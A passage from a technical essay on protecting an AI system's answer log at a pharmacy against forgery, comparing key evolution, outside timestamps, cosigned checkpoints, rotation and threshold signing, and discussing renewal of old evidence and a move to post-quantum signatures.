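The last entries before the theft are also weaker evidence than the formulas imply. In a crash attack, the intruder deletes the newest entries and crashes the machine, so the loss looks accidental. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) reports that earlier research found every existing secure logging system vulnerable to this attack. The paper's design changes one of the keys at random intervals, which makes it harder for the intruder to rewind the machine to a believable earlier state.

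Cryptography can reveal that a record was deleted but can't restore it. To preserve records, Schneier and Kelsey suggest write-once discs or paper, and mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) similarly argues for pairing a tamper-evident log with storage that nobody can rewrite.

The most important assumption for the pharmacy is that the old keys have been erased. A forgotten backup of the device's memory may still contain them. The pharmacy may also have copied A_0 on the first day, and it has no way to prove that it didn't. Key evolution therefore protects well against a thief who arrives later, but it protects against an operator who planned ahead only if a chip that the operator can't read generates and erases the keys.

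### Dates from outside the device

An outside timestamp doesn't depend on erasure. In the protocol by Adams and colleagues, the device sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority doesn't examine what the hash stands for. Because each record is chained to the previous one, a token for the day's last signature covers the whole log up to that point. The thief can get a token for the altered log on day 85, but it will be dated day 85.

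The timestamp token should cover the signature as well as the text. Otherwise it shows only that the text existed on day 20, and the thief could have signed it later. Adams and colleagues therefore have the signer submit a hash of the signature. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, by Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, standardises how to attach such tokens to records in COSE, a compact binary format for signed data.

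The test in the protocol's example of how to verify an old signature can accept a forged record. The verifier accepts the signature if the token's time is earlier than the date of revocation. If the thief forged and stamped a record on day 60 and the authority revoked the pharmacy's key on day 90, the record passes. The auditor has to compare the token's time with the date of the theft, so it matters whether anyone corrected the revocation date.

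A thief can also steal the time-stamping authority's key and use it to backdate tokens. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that the signer get tokens from two authorities. Even without a theft, an authority can invalidate its old tokens by shutting down carelessly. The tokens remain valid if it gives closure as the reason for revoking its own certificate, but verifiers must treat all of them as invalid if it gives no reason.

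A timestamp doesn't cover records added after it. *Mandato*, the logging system for AI agents' authorizations, stamps its checkpoints in this way and acknowledges that an operator can suppress records before the next stamp. If the pharmacy's log is stamped only at midnight, the pharmacy has until then to change an answer from that morning. *Mandato* suggests shorter intervals between stamps or cosigning.

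A cosigned checkpoint also includes the time. *tlog cosignature* specifies a 72-byte format for a witness's cosignature, with 8 bytes for the time and 64 for the signature. As with a timestamp, the records could not have been made after this time, but they may be older. Unlike a time-stamping authority, an honest witness will not sign a conflicting version of the log.

That refusal can also expose the theft. Suppose the thief extends the log with a forged record and gets the new checkpoint cosigned. When the device next submits its own checkpoint, the witness refuses it because it doesn't extend the last cosigned one. An honest pharmacy would then have reason to investigate within a day. A thief who also controls the device can avoid the conflict by adding the forged record to the device's own log.

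Devices can also date one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that periodically exchange their latest hashes, with each machine recording the others' hashes in its own log. If the pharmacy's device has done this with machines at twenty other businesses, a thief who wants to rewrite day 20 has to alter their logs too. Machines at twenty branches of the same pharmacy chain would protect much less against the chain's owner.

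### Rotation and threshold signing

Rotation means replacing the device key at regular intervals with a new random one. Suppose the pharmacy does this every 30 days and erases the old key each time. The thief on day 40 gets the second key, which puts days 31 to 60 in doubt. Days 1 to 30 are safe because their key no longer exists, and days 61 to 90 are safe unless the thief comes back. Key evolution by hashing can't protect later entries this way, because each new key is computed from the previous one.

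Verifiers have to enforce each key's validity dates, or the thief could use the second key to sign a record dated day 75. Someone other than the device also has to certify the new key. If a signature from the old key were enough, the thief could use the old key to certify a new key too. During the changeover, a log's checkpoints can carry signatures from both keys. *tlog checkpoint*, the specification for the checkpoint format, allows this by requiring readers to ignore signatures from keys they don't know.

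Threshold signing divides the private key among several parties, so that a minimum number of them must take part in every signature. The arithmetic is simplest for two parties and a Schnorr signature, the family to which Ed25519 belongs. The device holds x_1, an outside service holds x_2, and the private key is x = x_1 + x_2, which neither of them ever assembles. For each record, both contribute a one-time random number, r_1 and r_2, and compute a number c by hashing the record together with public values derived from r_1 and r_2. Then

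s_1 = r_1 + c × x_1

s_2 = r_2 + c × x_2

s = s_1 + s_2 = (r_1 + r_2) + c × x

All sums are modulo a large prime. The result s is an ordinary signature under the public key for x, so the auditor's program needs no changes. Real protocols add steps to stop one party from cheating the other.

A thief who copies the device's key share, x_1, can't sign alone but can pose as the device and ask the service to take part. The protection therefore depends on which requests the service refuses. It should reject requests with old dates or for log positions it has already signed, and keep its own list of requests. After a theft, the two parties can pick a random number d and switch to x_1 + d and x_2 − d. The sum and the public key stay the same, and the stolen share is useless once the service has erased its old one. If signing required any two of three parties, the log would also survive an outage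 of one of them, but a pharmacy that controlled two of the three could sign anything.

### Stolen on day 40, noticed on day 90

The table below compares five designs. An outsider steals only the device's current signing secret on day 40, and investigators later establish that date. Outside parties stamp or cosign the log every midnight. After day 90, the pharmacy cleans the device and replaces the key.

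| Design | Days 1–39 | Days 40–90 | After day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain signed chain | Nothing, because the thief can make identical-looking records | Nothing | Records under the new key |
| Key evolution | Content and order, because the old keys no longer exist | Nothing, because the thief can compute every later key | Records under a new starting key unrelated to the old one |
| Daily outside timestamps | Content and latest possible date, because the stamps predate the theft | Each stamped version existed by its date, but the thief may have written it, and there may be a rival version | Records under the new key, with new stamps |
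| Daily cosigned checkpoints | Content and latest possible date, with no rival version | One fixed sequence, though the thief may have added to it | Records under the new key, continuing the same log |
| Threshold signing | Content and order, if the service refused to sign old positions again | The service took part in each signature, but the thief may have made the request | Records under the same public key, with new shares |

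No design can show who wrote the records from days 40 to 90, because two parties could sign with the same key. The dates on which outside witnesses cosigned the log are still useful in some disputes. If witnesses cosigned a log on day 50 that contained the answer "8 grams", and a customer took an overdose on day 60, nobody invented that record in response to the overdose. Rerunning the model can also cast doubt on answers that a forger typed by hand.

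The results change if the pharmacy is the thief. Suppose it extracts the key on day 40 to remove the answer from day 20. With a plain chain, it succeeds. Key evolution stops it only if the old keys never left a chip that erased them. The timestamps and cosignatures from day 20 expose the change whatever the pharmacy kept, unless it prepared a rival log and had it stamped at the time. For an answer given on day 60, the pharmacy can simply sign "4 grams" before midnight, and every outside party will confirm the false record.

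The date of the theft may also be unknown. If the auditor knows only that the key was safe when she inspected the device on day 15, she has to doubt who wrote every record from day 16 onward. The cosigned checkpoints still show what the log contained each night. They are the best single choice of the five because they require neither trust in erasure nor an exact date for the theft to show that nobody rewrote the log. Key evolution adds little overhead and protects the records made since the last checkpoint.

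### When an algorithm fails

A break in a signature algorithm has the same effect as stealing every key that uses it. The attacker could forge the device's signatures, as well as those of the chip maker, the time-stamping authority and all ten witnesses if they use the same algorithm. Adding more parties helps only if some of them use an algorithm based on different mathematics.

The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December 2026 make this a present concern. Their researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models, and the companies consulted the US government on what to publish and when. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. They withheld the algorithms' names, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also didn't specify in their joint statement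 whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. The older public-key algorithms seem the most likely to be affected, since the companies recommend the post-quantum standards that replace them as the remedy.

Business Today's later report, *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, adds no technical details to the statement. Three US agencies had said on 2 December that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

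The missing dates matter as much as the missing names for an old log, because the day someone first learned to forge signatures is equivalent to day 40 for every log that uses the algorithm. The weaknesses have always existed, so someone may have found them before the two companies did. An auditor therefore can't pick a date before which all signatures are certainly genuine.

Schneier and Kelsey's key-evolution scheme has an advantage here because it protects each entry with hashes and shared secrets instead of signatures. However, the logging machine sends the initial secret, A_0, to the trusted machine under public-key encryption. Someone who recorded that message and later broke the encryption could recover A_0 and forge the log from its first entry.

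### Renewing old evidence

If a signature algorithm breaks, anyone can forge new records under every key at once, but a hash that an outsider wrote down years ago still identifies only one record. Hash functions may fail more gradually. The first practical attack is usually a collision between two records that the forger has prepared. Replacing an existing honest record is much harder, because the forger must match a hash that is already fixed, so it may become possible only years after the first collisions.

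*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) specifies how to keep evidence usable for 30 years or more by renewing it, in one of two ways, before the old algorithm fails.

If the signature algorithm behind a timestamp T_1 is becoming weak, or the authority's certificate is about to expire, the archive hashes T_1 and has an authority stamp the hash:

T_2 = Stamp(H(T_1))

T_2 shows that T_1 existed while forging it was still infeasible. Getting T_2 takes one small request, however long the log is, because the archive doesn't need the original records.

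If the hash function is becoming weak, T_1 may soon match more than one record, and stamping it again won't help. The archive has to go back to every record d_i, together with its chain of earlier timestamps t_i, and hash both with a new function H':

a_i = H'(H'(d_i) || H'(t_i))

It then builds a Merkle tree over these values and gets a new timestamp for the root. (The standard sorts the two inner hashes before joining them.) An auditor later checks that each timestamp was still valid when the next one was made. Only the newest has to be valid on the day she checks.

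The second kind of renewal conflicts with privacy. If the pharmacy has deleted a customer's answer, nobody can hash it again, although the evidence for the other records survives. A witness that holds only hashes can't do this renewal for the pharmacy.

Both kinds can come too late, because an algorithm may have been weak for some time before the public learns of it. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least two evidence records that use different hash functions, authorities and signature algorithms. The pharmacy could begin by having two services stamp the latest hash of its log, at least one of them with a post-quantum signature. After that, nobody could forge more old entries unnoticed, though the stamps wouldn't prove that the existing ones were genuine.

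### Moving to post-quantum signatures

New logs can use a post-quantum algorithm from the start. *tlog checkpoint* now recommends that logs sign their checkpoints with ML-DSA-44, a version of NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Its signatures take 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, but that is still little data for a log that signs one checkpoint a day.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. According to Anthropic's notice, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The company still rates ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-DSA relies on.

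This is a reason to combine algorithms rather than to delay. In The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommends hybrid schemes that use several systems. Each log checkpoint could carry an ML-DSA signature and one from SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that depends only on hash functions. If the verifier requires both signatures, a forger has to break both algorithms.

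The device is harder to upgrade. A post-quantum signature from the device key proves little if the maker's certificate for the chip uses a broken algorithm, because a forger could then certify a chip that doesn't exist. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA wants owners of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which may be impossible to update after purchase. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027. A pharmacy has no such deadline, and its chip may never support the new algorithms. The pharmacy can still ask for post-quantum cosignatures on its checkpoints, because the witnesses' keys don't depend on the chip.
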